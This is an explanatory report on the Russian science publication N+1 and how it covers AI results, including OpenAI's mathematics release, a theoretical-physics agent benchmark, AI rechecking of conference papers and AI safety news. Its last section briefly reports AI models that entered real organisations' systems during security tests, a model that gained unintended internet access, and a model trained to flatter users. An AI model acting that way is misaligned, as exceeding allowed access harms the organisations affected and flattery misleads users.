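# Andrey Konyaev's N+1 as a Russian-language source on AI research

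## What N+1 is, who writes it and who pays for it

N+1, also written "N + 1", is a Russian online publication about science and technology. Andrey Konyaev, a former editor of the science section at the news site Lenta.ru, launched it in the mid-2010s. Its writers report new papers and discoveries in many fields, including archaeology, space flight and artificial intelligence. The site also runs longer articles, texts by outside authors and material that companies pay for. Readers who arrive from a search engine may not see at once which kind they are reading.

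Before N+1, Konyaev started Obrazovach, an educational page on the social network VKontakte, in 2014. Bird in Flight's *Magazine About Science is Launched in Russia*, a short report on the opening of N+1, says the page had more than 200,000 followers and that Russia's Ministry of Education and Science had shortlisted it for an award. N+1 was a bigger project, planned to publish more than 20 articles a day on biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics, space research and technology. That is over 7,000 a year, a pace that mostly suits quick reports of other people's work.

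Bird in Flight presents Konyaev as the person who opened the magazine and gives him no other title. It is unclear whether he later served as chief editor or publisher, or whether he still runs N+1 in 2026. Other people sign its AI articles from the autumn of 2026, and his founding the magazine is poor evidence that he edited a particular text in it a decade later. N+1 was still publishing on 4 December 2026, when it ran Sergei Kolenov's (2026) report on a group of Asian wild pigs, *Африканская чума свиней почти уничтожила бабирусс* ("African swine fever has almost wiped out the babirusas").

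### Readers and revenue

N+1 began as a business. Bird in Flight, citing the Moscow magazine The Village, reports that it expected to earn 400 to 1,500 rubles for every thousand views of a banner aimed at "young and educated people". At those rates, an article with one banner and 10,000 views would earn 4,000 to 15,000 rubles. Because this income depends on views, an extra day spent checking a laboratory's claim raises an article's cost but not its banner revenue, unless readers come back because they trust the site.

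The advertisers seem to have got the audience they were promised. A representative told ITMO News, the news site of ITMO University in St Petersburg, that about 85% of N+1's readers were young men from big cities who had a higher education or were getting one. Specialists read N+1 too. The representative recalled an article about a tenth-grade pupil who had found a counterexample to a geometry conjecture by Danzer and Grünbaum. Mathematicians who read it began discussing the pupil's work and found several more counterexamples.

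The speaker attributed the growth of popular science in Russia to technology in everyday life, state strategies for science, and advertising. The speaker argued that a phone company can no longer just call itself better than its rivals but has to explain why, which involves some science. Universities also take part because they want to tell the public about their work, so they train people to do it. This fairly describes two outside interests that appear in N+1's AI coverage in 2026, a bank that sells education and a research institute that employs a science writer.

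By late 2026 banner ads were no longer N+1's only visible source of money. The site's menu has a page for advertisers and a category called "partner material", and a banner at the top offers a subscription. It is unclear how much each contributes.

### The difficulty score

Every N+1 article has a number that rates its difficulty. According to Bird in Flight, the idea at launch was for the editor to assess both the effort that went into writing the text and the effort a reader would probably need to understand it. A text can take days to write and still be easy to read, and a single number doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of effort.

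In 2026 the score appears beside the date, to one decimal place, and links to a page for its whole-number band, so 4.1 and 4.5 both link to level 4. The values can look odd. Egor Konyukhov (2026), in *Ученые проверили агенты больших языковых моделей на 50 задачах теоретической физики* ("Scientists tested large language model agents on 50 problems in theoretical physics"), reported how AI agents, which are language models that have tools and carry out a task in several steps, did on unpublished research problems. That article scores 2.9, while Kolenov's report from the following month, *Олуши и буревестники с аудиорегистраторами подслушали рыболовные суда* ("Gannets and shearwaters with audio recorders eavesdropped on fishing vessels") (2026), scores 4.1.

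So an article on research-level physics counts as easier than one on seabirds. This makes sense if the score describes how hard the text is to read. It is easy to follow the statement that the best agent solved 49 of 50 problems, but it takes a physicist to judge whether the agent really solved them and whether the problems were a fair sample of research. A low score on an AI article therefore doesn't mean that its claims are easy to check, and the score doesn't measure how good the evidence is.

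### Four kinds of article

Most of N+1's coverage of new AI results consists of news items, in which its own writers report on one paper, result or event. These items have addresses under /news/ and are timestamped to the minute. The N+1 representative who spoke to ITMO News thought such items should be recent, since nobody would accept old political news, and gave a bad example. A story about whales that communicate at frequencies no other whales use spread on Russian social networks in 2015, although an American publication had first run it in 1980 and other media had picked it up again in the 1990s and 2000s.

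N+1's remedy was to tie each item to a moment, such as the publication of a press release, and then to write at some length about why the result matters, what came before it and what is happening in the field now. Konyukhov's and Kolenov's items both follow this pattern, opening with the finding and a link to the paper, then going back to earlier work before describing the new study. Tying items to a moment keeps stale stories out, but it also lets journals, universities and AI companies strongly influence what counts as news on a given day, because they choose when to publish.

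The pace has probably dropped since the launch. The print version of each article has a number in its web address, 74865 for Konyukhov's item of 16 October 2026 and 75158 for Kolenov's of 27 November. If N+1 numbers its texts in sequence, it produced fewer than 300 in those six weeks, or roughly seven a day, which is well below 20.

Longer features appear under /material/. One is Diana Rozova's *Теперь теорема?* ("A theorem now?", 2026), about the mathematician Levent Alpöge's announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, worked out with the AI model Claude. The subtitle describes the proof as "possible", and the introduction includes the question of whether the hypothesis can now be called a theorem. The feature came out a week after the announcement and has a score of 5.1. Rozova explains the mathematics first, starting with Euler's infinite series of 1737, and then turns to the AI.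 Features of this kind open much as news items do, with the author's name followed directly by the text, and a reader can reasonably take both as N+1's own work, for which its editors are responsible.

Outside authors write N+1's columns, which appear under /blog/. Some of these authors are individuals and others are organisations. For example, N + 1's *Суперцветение* (2026), which shares its title with a book about the harm communication technology does to society, names the publisher Alpina Non-Fiction as its author. The menu also links would-be contributors to an April 2022 blog page whose address contains *samotek*, Russian publishing slang for unsolicited manuscripts.

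A column can carry a one-line notice under the author's name that the editors' opinion may differ from the author's. Marat Khamadeev's (2026) *Не читал, но осуждаю* ("Haven't read it, but I condemn it", a Soviet-era catchphrase) has one. The notice distances N+1 from the author's opinions, but not from factual errors such as a wrong figure or a misread paper, and it leaves open who checks for those. Khamadeev also writes as "we", and refers readers to an earlier column on AI and peer review that "we" published the year before, so a reader who misses the notice will take the “we” to be N+1.

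Partner material, which N+1 makes with or for a paying partner, has its own label in the menu but does not seem to have its own kind of web address. A banner in the middle of Khamadeev's column advertises the 5G service of T2, a Russian mobile operator, and links to another N+1 page. That page is quite likely partner material, since an operator's banner advertises it, but it is filed under /material/ just like Rozova's feature. Readers who want to know whether a company was involved in an article therefore have to look for the label.

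### AIRI's science writer

Khamadeev is a theoretical physicist and the science writer at AIRI, a Russian artificial intelligence research institute. N+1 published two columns by him on consecutive days in November 2026. The first, *Не читал, но осуждаю*, is about using AI agents to recheck conference papers. The second, *Вправить мозги* (roughly, "Knocking some sense in") (Khamadeev, 2026), is about programming in the space of a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

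For the first column, Khamadeev consulted two experts on the quality of peer review at machine-learning conferences. Ivan Oseledets, the general director of Khamadeev's employer, AIRI, granted that the flood of submissions makes reviews shallower but thought the problem should not be exaggerated. Ivan Rubachev of Yandex Research, the research arm of a Russian technology company, said that in his experience the quality had not fundamentally changed in recent years.

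The byline gives Khamadeev's job at AIRI and the introduction gives Oseledets's, so an attentive reader can see the connection. It is still an unusual position for a journalist, and an employee who interviews his own director is badly placed to press him, or to leave him out if someone else would have been a better choice. The second expert helps, because he works elsewhere and gives his own view. But he also comes from machine learning, and both men play down the problems with reviewing in their field. They may well be right, but an editor with no tie to either organisation might have looked for a third person who disagreed.

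There is no sign that AIRI paid for the column, which N+1 files under "IT" and not under partner material. Both sides may benefit without a fee, since N+1 gets a competent text on a technical subject and AIRI's director appears before a large educated audience as an authority on the field. It is unclear whether N+1, AIRI or both pay Khamadeev for the work. It is also unclear who founded or funds AIRI, since the byline names only the institute. The funding matters because, if it came from a company that sells AI products, a column praising a technique the company uses would call for more suspicion than one about conference reviewing.

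### T-Bank's promotion

Konyukhov's item on the physics problems involves a different kind of outside interest, because it promotes courses from T-Bank, a Russian bank. Two banners above the headline lead to the bank's education service. The second paragraph, where a reader expects the story to continue, says the item is so easy to understand that even a schoolchild could get the gist. It then asks whether the reader is as comfortable with mathematics, and recommends T-Bank's courses and a Moscow programming school for children. An image below it has the caption "Want to increase the difficulty? We'll teach you."

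Kolenov's item on seabirds, which scores 4.1 compared with 2.9 for Konyukhov's, has the paragraph in the same place but opens it with the opposite claim. It begins by saying that the news item is hard and that an interest in animals is not enough to follow research in zoology, which requires deep knowledge, including mathematics. The same courses follow, along with a mathematics contest two days later. The campaign is probably long, because the contest link's tracking code ends in 1126, which fits the contest's date in November 2026, and the code for the courses ends in 0326, which by the same reading would be March.

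Most of this is evidence against T-Bank influencing N+1's AI reporting. The bank's promotion appears in zoology articles as readily as in AI ones, so the bank does not appear to be choosing the subject. It sells courses, and gains nothing if readers think better or worse of the agents in the physics study. It also has no reason to want the difficulty score changed, since easy and hard articles lead to the same pitch.

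The paragraph's form is more troubling than its content. It starts as a comment on the article, in what sounds like the editors' voice, and becomes a sales text within three sentences. Its wording doesn't identify it as advertising, though the images or page design may. Whoever wrote it also knew the subject and difficulty score of each item, so an editorial judgement is now used directly in an advertiser's copy. It is unclear whether the people who sell the advertising see the article before publication or only its topic and score. A news item about T-Bank's own technology with the same paragraph in the middle would be a harder test of N+1's independence.

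## How N+1 reports AI results and checks the claims

N+1's short news items about new AI results mostly repeat the laboratory's claims and describe the evidence for them, fairly accurately apart from some headlines. N+1 tests claims more in its longer features and columns, by asking outside experts and returning later with corrections. People from AIRI, the research institute that employs one of its columnists, often help with this.

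### OpenAI's 372 results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics by a model it had not yet made public. N+1 covered it the next evening in a two-paragraph news item by Natalya Samoilova (2026), *Внутренняя модель OpenAI получила 372 новых решения математических задач* ("OpenAI's internal model has obtained 372 new solutions to mathematical problems"). Samoilova reports that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, which form 372 families of results in seventeen areas of mathematics. She adds that some of the proofs also exist in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

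The headline goes further than the text, because a family of results is not always a solution. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions only "new mathematical results". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company described them as 372 results that "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%, or about 234 full solutions and 100 partial ones. N+1's headline figure is therefore almost 60% too high.

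Samoilova's own examples include both kinds. A counterexample to Kaplansky's zero-divisor conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra, settles that conjecture. The new bounds on the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size, are an improvement but leave the question open. The result in the subheading, on the chromatic number of the plane, is also an improvement on an open question.

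The item also leaves out how many problems the model tried. Leech and colleagues put the number at about 4,000, so roughly one attempt in eleven led to a result that OpenAI chose to publish. That rate is still extraordinary for open problems in mathematics, but a list of successes alone gives a different impression. OpenAI's announcement said the release included statistics on attempted problems, so a reporter could have looked for them.

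It is harder to understand why Samoilova also leaves out the result that Leech and colleagues put first, a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof shows that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, where earlier work had excluded only a thin, narrowing region. It was the most striking progress on the Riemann hypothesis until the full proof in November. Samoilova lists number theory among the fields in the release, but she may have preferred to describe the colouring problem because a reader can understand it in one sentence.

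No outside mathematician appears in the item. The nearest thing to a caveat is OpenAI's statement that the release was meant mainly for independent checking and further work by mathematicians. The next morning Russian readers could find more in InoSMI's *Новый прорыв ИИ. OpenAI объявила о решении сотен математических задач* (2026), a translation of a Scientific American report. In it, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said the claim that a single agent had solved the problems in one go should be treated as unverified until OpenAI named the model and others could reproduce the results. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto saw no reason to ask the company to keep the answers secret. The report also said that an advisory group had asked companies to disclose the model, the exact prompt and the computing time for each result. OpenAI gave an average computing time, and Leech and colleagues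 found prompts for only ten of the proofs.

The release came out at one in the morning Moscow time (six in the evening on the US east coast), and N+1's item is timestamped 19:44 the same day in Moscow. Those 19 hours were too short for anyone to check 722 manuscripts, but long enough to ask a mathematician for a comment.

### Is the chromatic number of the plane really not five?

The chromatic number of the plane is the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point of an infinite flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Two colours are too few because the corners of a triangle with sides of one unit need three. Seven are enough because hexagons slightly less than one unit across can cover the plane in a repeating pattern that keeps hexagons of the same colour more than one unit apart. Mathematicians have long known a figure of seven points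 for which three colours fail. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey found a much larger set of points that rules out four, which left five, six and seven as the possible values.

Samoilova reports that the model proved that five colours are not enough, and that the proof also exists in Lean. N+1 correctly states that the number is therefore six or seven, and its explanation is good for its length. However, the result does not solve the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks for the exact number.

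An argument that passes a check in Lean is very unlikely to contain a mistake. The check doesn't show whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, and Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed the match for the release. They counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, so N+1's phrase "some of the proofs" is fair. The colouring problem is short to state, so a mismatch there should be easy to spot.

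N+1 mentioned the release again on 16 October, when Konyukhov used it as background for a news item on physics. He repeated the phrase "372 new solutions", which carried the headline's error into a second article. He also described the chromatic result as a "check" of the number five, which is vaguer than Samoilova's wording and leaves it unclear whether five was ruled out.

However, Konyukhov added the most useful fact in either item: OpenAI had since withdrawn several of the solutions as wrong because of a sign error. He linked to the company's list of changes. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs (under 1% of the 372) and another 14 that needed repairs, and noted that repairs are normal in work at the frontier of mathematics. Konyukhov doesn't say how many solutions were withdrawn. He mentions the withdrawals straight after the chromatic number result, so a hasty reader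 could think that result was withdrawn too, though nothing he writes suggests this.

This is a real correction, but readers of the first item probably wouldn't look for it in the background section of a story about theoretical physics.

### Fifty physics problems with known answers

The rest of Konyukhov's item is a better example of how N+1 describes evidence. Its source is *TheoPhysEval*, a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) by Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026). They asked specialists for research problems whose answers were known to the contributor, easy to verify, hard to guess and not publicly available. Many contributors changed a calculation from one of their recent papers enough to give a new answer. The final set has 50 problems in eleven areas, from fluid flow to gravity.

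Five AI agents worked on the problems without human hints in two settings, realistic and isolated. They could run programs in both, but could search the web only in the realistic setting. A program then compared their final answers with the reference answers.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
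| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The small difference between the columns surprised the physicists, because many of the problems need formulas from particular papers. They concluded that the models have memorised large parts of the literature.

One problem that Konyukhov describes is to find the Page time, the moment when the entropy of the radiation stops growing, for black holes in a four-dimensional spacetime. Konyukhov loosely calls it a problem about information disappearing in a black hole, but his account of the work is accurate. An agent has to find an earlier paper that solved a similar problem in five dimensions, adapt the equations to four and write a program to solve them numerically. Chandra and colleagues report that one of the earlier paper's authors needed about a day for this. Two of the weaker agents, Gemini and GLM, found the right formulas but did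 not adapt them.

The preprint is open about its limits:

- The problems are "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. None is an important open problem.
- Each agent went through the full set only once in each setting, and a second run could give different scores.
- Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the answers may have leaked to the companies that train the models.
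- The physicists first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, then found errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, the agent's answers matched.

Because of these corrections, the score of 49 depends partly on answers that changed after the agent replied. The corrections were probably right, since the contributors agreed to them, but an error that an expert and the agent shared would have gone unnoticed.

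N+1 reports the first limit in its headline, which ends "with known answers", and again in the black-hole example, which shows the agent adapting existing work. It also says in the opening that the source is a preprint. It doesn't mention the single run, the possible leaks or the corrected solutions in the headline, subheading or opening paragraph, and many people read no further. The subheading gives the accuracy as 98%. If the 50 problems were a random sample of such calculations, one failure would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%.

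"With known answers" is an important qualification. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and the model's average solve rate was 14.0%. The two tests differ in subject matter and grading, so the gap between 98% and 14% is only a rough guide, but without those three words the headline would have led readers to expect far too much.

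Konyukhov writes that scientists from six countries did the work under Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bangalore. The preprint does list affiliations in six countries, but it also lists a second coordinator, Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Gemini came third, so there is little reason to suspect favouritism.

### Asking mathematicians about Navier–Stokes

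N+1 was more careful with an earlier claim by OpenAI. On 8 September 2026 the company announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of them. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. The problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or its speed can become infinite at some point.

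The next morning the Russian news site Vesti published Mulko's (2026) *ИИ-модель OpenAI решила одну из семи задач тысячелетия* ("OpenAI's AI model has solved one of the seven Millennium Problems"). Vesti stated the claim as fact in the headline and attributed it to the company in the subheading. The same day N+1 published a feature, *Какие ваши доказательства* ("What's your proof?"), which its editors had asked two AIRI mathematicians, Valentin Khrulkov and Vladimir Fanaskov (2026), to write. In the subheading, N+1 asked whether the model had really solved the problem.

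The feature's introduction reports that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had accused OpenAI of borrowing ideas. The accusation was worth reporting, but neither man was neutral. The feature explains that Buckmaster had worked on the same equations for years, and Alpöge later used Claude, a rival company's model, for the Riemann proof.

Khrulkov and Fanaskov also give readers a reason for caution that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of OpenAI, by listing earlier attempts on the problem. Penelope Smith posted a proof in 2006 and withdrew it the next month after finding an error. Colleagues of the Kazakh mathematician Mukhtarbay Otelbaev found a flaw in his proof within weeks of its publication in 2014. They mistakenly include Thomas Hou and Jiajie Chen's work among the failed proofs, though it was a successful result on a different problem, involving a related set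 of equations.

OpenAI's claim held up, so Vesti's headline was right. Two weeks later, Antipov (2026) judged in *Задача решена, загадка осталась. Парадокс победы OpenAI* ("The problem is solved, the mystery remains") that the proof formally met the Clay Institute's terms. N+1's question was still the better response on 9 September, when almost nobody had had time to read the proof. N+1 also explained the mathematics, which was useful to readers whether or not the claim was right. Its later feature on the Riemann hypothesis took the same approach.

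### AI agents that recheck papers

In the first of his two November columns, Khamadeev described a hackathon called ICML 2026 Open Reproductions, in which AI did the checking. ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, received more than 24,000 papers in 2026 and accepted more than 6,000. Reviewers had little time to assess the submissions, and one reviewer of an accepted paper admitted to not having checked all the proofs carefully.

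The hackathon ran from 15 July to 2 August. A participant chose an accepted paper and gave an AI agent its text and the organisers' list of its claims. The agent then tried to repeat the work and check those claims. Several people could take the same paper, which the organisers encouraged. Each participant published a log with a description of the work, the code and the results, and could attach a detailed record of what the agent had done. A language model, GLM-5.2, then judged the logs.

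Participants tried to reproduce more than 2,000 papers, about a third of those that ICML had accepted. They found errors that reviewers had missed, and the column's subheading says that agents "disputed" the results of hundreds of papers. The word fits because an agent can fail to repeat an experiment not only when the paper is wrong, but also when the description is incomplete, the computer isn't powerful enough or the agent makes a mistake. Using a second language model as the judge doesn't remove this doubt. GLM 5.3, a later version of the judge model, came last with web search in the physics test and made some errors that an expert would have noticed at once, although judging a log is a different task from solving a problem.

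The column's two experts differ on what peer review is for. Ivan Oseledets, AIRI's director, sees it as a coarse filter that catches plainly weak or unsound work even when the review is superficial. He thinks the main difficulties are tired reviewers, conflicts of interest and chance, but that a really strong idea will win recognition despite them. Ivan Rubachev of Yandex Research thinks the bigger problem is that the number of papers is growing much faster than the number of good ones. He also thinks reviewers' decisions matter less than they seem to, because other researchers may already be winning competitions with a paper's methods while it is still under review.

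Rubachev's point is more useful for judging the hackathon. If researchers build on papers before reviewers have finished, a quick check by agents could help them even when it is often wrong, as long as a person looks at the log before calling a paper false. Oseledets's filter only has to keep bad work out, and errors in hundreds of accepted papers would be evidence that it lets a lot through.

In his second column, Khamadeev asks whether programming in a neural network's weights can change machine learning. Researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra read, write and edit the weights of other models directly. GPT-6 Astra changed a few hundredths of a percent of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and noticeably improved its results on mathematics tests without the usual further training. The researchers called this a new paradigm.

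Khamadeev asks in his introduction whether it is really a revolution, and he reports a failure alongside the successes. GPT-6 Astra could not identify from the weights alone which of two copies of a small model had been trained to flatter its users more. He also explains that the job gets harder when the stronger model can't process all the weights at once. Since the largest models have trillions of weights, the column's evidence supports at most a "perhaps" in answer to its headline.

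### Retracted science and older coverage

N+1 has a regular section called «Научные закрытия», or "scientific closures", a play on the Russian for "scientific discoveries". Khamadeev describes it as the place where N+1 writes about papers in various fields that needed correction or retraction after publication. The section is a good sign in a publication that depends on new results, because a retraction usually attracts less interest than the original discovery.

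AI results fit awkwardly into N+1's retractions section. Journals issue formal retraction notices that a reporter can find and cite, but a company can withdraw a result by editing a list in its online repository. N+1 filed the item that mentions OpenAI's withdrawn proofs under physics and IT. It is unclear whether the retractions section covered them separately.

It is also unclear whether N+1 handled AI claims differently in earlier years. Its searchable archive is incomplete, and headline searches found none of its own reports on AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2, GPT-3 or the launch of ChatGPT. They also found no statement by Konyaev on AI in mathematics or on hype, though N+1 may well have published such reports and statements. Its AI coverage in 2026 went beyond OpenAI's announcements. Samoilova's item links to a July report on a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by the model Claude Fable,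 and to a long June feature on how neural networks solve mathematical problems.

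## What N+1 tells readers about AI safety and risk

N+1 has published several texts about technology's harms, but many of them are about social networks or privacy, not AI. It is unclear how much it has covered AI systems that misbehave or escape human control. Searches for its articles on two major events found nothing, but they reached too little of its archive to show that it ignored them. Other Russian outlets put such stories in their headlines in 2026.

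### Strict and broad senses of safety

In the strict sense, AI safety coverage is reporting on whether AI systems behave as intended, whether people can keep them under control, and whether they could cause large-scale harm. Examples are stories about a model that deceives its operators and warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. In a broader sense, it also includes reporting on everyday harms, such as damage to peer review, privacy or attention, which a technology can cause even when it does what its makers and users want. For example, a messaging app can work as intended and still leave people unsure who else can read their conversations.

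Khamadeev's two columns of November 2026 fall on different sides of this line. In his column on rechecking conference papers, he mentions that researchers already use language models to prepare reviews. A model that writes a fluent but shallow review for a tired reviewer has done what the reviewer asked, so the damage to science is an everyday harm.

Khamadeev's column on editing a network's weights comes closer to the strict sense, because of the test in which GPT-6 Astra tried to spot the more flattering model. Flattery is a fault in a model's behaviour, and developers would benefit from finding it in the weights before release. But the column is about a new way of programming, so a reader looking for AI safety news would probably not open it.

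### Peer review, privacy and attention

N+1's clearest text on an everyday harm from AI is a June 2025 column, *Давай разберем тобою написанное* ("Let's go through what you've written"). According to Khamadeev, it discusses the risks to research assessment when scientists use large language models to write reviews. It is unclear which risks it covers and how good its evidence is. The subject suits N+1 because some of its readers are scientists who write or receive reviews.

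N+1 had an earlier project on the problems of a high-technology future, called New Ethics. The N+1 representative who spoke to ITMO News gave examples of the questions it was meant to discuss:

- What does it mean if someone "likes" your photo on Instagram?
- How should you react if an enemy comments on your husband's photos?
- Should intelligence agencies have access to private information and correspondence?
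- Where does private space begin and end?

The representative wanted the general public to join in, not only scientists and science writers. Members of the project's editorial team had noticed that people constantly talked about the same things on the underground and on trams, for practical reasons rather than out of curiosity. The representative also expected laws on these matters eventually, and thought they should respect long-standing practices and people's habits.

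This argument is good when applied to everyday harms, because anyone who uses a messenger knows something about privacy that a lawmaker might miss. It is weaker for AI safety, strictly defined. People on a tram have no experience of a model misbehaving in a laboratory test, or of a catastrophe that has not happened. On those subjects, the public depends much more on journalists who can read technical reports. It is unclear whether New Ethics ever addressed AI, or how long it lasted.

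On 30 October 2026 N+1 published an excerpt from *Суперцветение* ("Superbloom"), a book by the technology writer Nicholas Carr. N+1's introduction summarizes Carr's thesis that means of communication, from the telegraph to social networks, cause conflict and misconceptions instead of helping people understand each other. The book's Russian publisher, Alpina Non-Fiction, supplied the excerpt, and N+1 linked to the book's page on the publisher's site in the introduction. The excerpt therefore shows what N+1 chose to publish, but not how its writers report on harm.

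The excerpt is about Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs who published a mathematical theory of communication in 1948. Shannon wanted to fit as many calls as possible onto a telephone network. He treated every message as a code that travels through a channel with measurable capacity and noise. Better coding could compress messages or correct errors. The meaning of the messages didn't matter to the engineering problem. Carr compares this to an eighteenth-century courier, who cared about the route and the risk of theft but not about what a letter said.

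Such a system could carry every message quickly and cheaply and still do everyday harm if the messages make people angrier. The passage on Shannon explains an idea but gives no evidence that social networks have this effect. It is also about telephones, so readers learn little about AI from it.

Three weeks later N+1 ran an excerpt from a book that takes nearly the opposite view. *Зависимость, отвлечение, скука* ("Dependence, Distraction, Boredom", 2026), from the media company Teller, is a Russian translation of a book by the media researcher Susanna Paasonen. Paasonen thinks the usual account of the harm social networks do is too simple. She analysed 174 student essays about what happens when media and communication fail. Some students described themselves as dependent on the internet, using Finnish words that can mean either "dependence" or "addiction".

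Paasonen argues that much of this dependence comes from how universities and daily life now work. Students have to upload files, check email and use online courses, and during the pandemic they could not have given up computers even if they had wanted to. One student used the internet to choose a bus, find lunch and arrange to meet friends. Calling this an addiction like alcoholism would be misleading. The essays are good evidence of how students describe their lives, but they can't show whether social networks damage memory or attention.

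N+1's writers have reported on this kind of harm themselves. N+1's introduction to the Paasonen excerpt links to their October 2025 news item on social networks and declining cognitive function. By publishing both books, N+1 also gave readers two sides of a dispute. Nothing comparable has turned up for the dispute over whether AI could escape human control.

### Five events in AI safety

Five events from 2023 and 2026, all widely reported elsewhere, offer a simple test of N+1's coverage in the strict sense, but searches for N+1 articles covered only two of them.

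| Date | Event | N+1 article |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | An open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. | None found |
| May 2023 | AI researchers and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. | Not checked |
| July–September 2026 | Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. | None found |
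| September 2026 | OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access. | Not checked |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards for behaving as intended. | Not checked |

"None found" is a weak result because it comes from one search per event. Three more searches on AI safety in general also turned up no N+1 article on the subject, but they did not include *выравнивание* (the Russian word for alignment), "existential risk", or the names of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two of the best-known writers on the danger from advanced AI. These searches could have missed even a long N+1 feature on any of these.

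Russian readers could learn about the 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, announced it alongside an item on why the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, two appeals by atomic scientists in 1945, were still relevant. In Russian, T-invariant's *Letter from Billionaires* (2023) reported that more than a thousand people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The signatories wanted developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, until there were common safety rules, and governments to step in if a pause could not happen quickly.

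Anthropic's disclosure reached a mass audience in Russia almost at once. Life.ru's *Модели Claude во время испытаний взломали системы трёх реальных организаций* (2026) ("Claude models hacked the systems of three real organisations during tests") appeared early on 31 July. Life.ru is a general news site with financial support from Russia's Ministry of Digital Development, so readers could find the story without a specialist or foreign source.

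The newspaper Argumenty Nedeli also covered it, in *Разработчики подтвердили, что их нейросеть «сорвалась с цепей»* ("Developers confirmed that their neural network 'broke its chains'", 2026). The newspaper added that Anthropic had begun its review after a similar case with OpenAI's models that month. The headline is hype. In a September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic attributed the models' internet access to a misconfiguration, though it also judged that they had behaved recklessly. A careful explanation of what went wrong, like those N+1 gives of mathematical results, would have helped anyone who had seen only the headline.

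### Why might N+1's safety coverage be hard to find?

This may be because N+1 reports scientific papers more than company or policy news. An open letter or a cancelled product launch has no new result to explain, unlike the study behind Konyukhov's item on physics problems.

The same would apply to much of the safety news in other Russian outlets. CNews's *«Крестный отец ИИ» призвал запретить сверхмощные нейросети* (2026) reported on 8 September that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted to ban extremely powerful neural networks because they could destroy humanity. Antipov reported in October on the security news site SecurityLab that David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI, wanted AI to have safeguards as strict as a nuclear reactor's. Robinson had been responsible for 12 of the company's key launches and no longer believed in trial and error. Both men have relevant experience,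 but they offered warnings rather than new findings. A publication that concentrates on research could reasonably leave such stories to others.

But N+1 does cover company news when there is enough science in it. Its stories on OpenAI's 372 mathematical results and Navier–Stokes proof did not begin with a journal article. A preference for papers also can't explain a lack of stories about safety research, since many papers on AI safety are published.

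One such story, Yuri Medvedev's *Созданная учеными формула ловит момент, когда ИИ начинает давать сомнительные ответы* ("A formula created by scientists catches the moment when AI starts giving dubious answers"), appeared in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta on 10 October 2026. It described a formula from American researchers, who pictured a model's search for an answer as movement across a landscape where some valleys hold good answers and others harmful ones. The formula describes the point at which the model crosses from a safe valley into a dangerous one, and the key quantity is how fast the model is approaching that point. The researchers tried the formula on seven models from three companies, and its prediction matched the model's behaviour in 18 of 19 cases of switching.

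The figure leaves some doubt about how useful the formula would be as a warning system. It comes from only 19 cases, so the true success rate could be about 75%. It also covers only cases in which a model did switch, so it doesn't show how often the formula would raise a false alarm.

The story would have suited N+1 very well, as it has a paper, some mathematics and a result that needs explaining, but the search that found Medvedev's article returned no N+1 version. One missing search result is far too little evidence that N+1 passed over this and similar studies. If it did, its preference for papers would not be the reason, and its editors would seem to have little interest in the subject.

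The better explanation for now is that the searches reached only a small part of N+1's archive. Nearly all the N+1 articles they returned date from the autumn of 2026, more than three years after the open letter. Older articles clearly exist, since the introduction to the Paasonen excerpt links to N+1 texts from September 2023 and October 2025. The number in the excerpt's print address is above 75,000, which suggests that the searches found only a tiny fraction of N+1's articles.

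Failing to find an article is only weak evidence that N+1 never published one, as a rough calculation shows. If there was a 50% chance that N+1 covered the 2023 letter, and a search had a 10% chance of finding such an article, finding nothing would lower the chance of coverage only to about 47%. A search for the 2026 disclosures might do better because they are recent. If it had a 50% chance of finding an existing article, finding nothing would lower the chance of coverage from 50% to about 33%, so an article could still easily exist. These starting figures are guesses, but any plausible ones for 2023 would give a similar result.

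There may also be a difference in taste. The representative told ITMO News that science news is a good distraction from personal problems, financial crises and politics, and called it "a place where all the news is good ones". An editor who shared this view might prefer a new theorem to a warning about extinction, though N+1 also reports bad news, such as retracted papers and a disease that nearly wiped out a species of wild pig.

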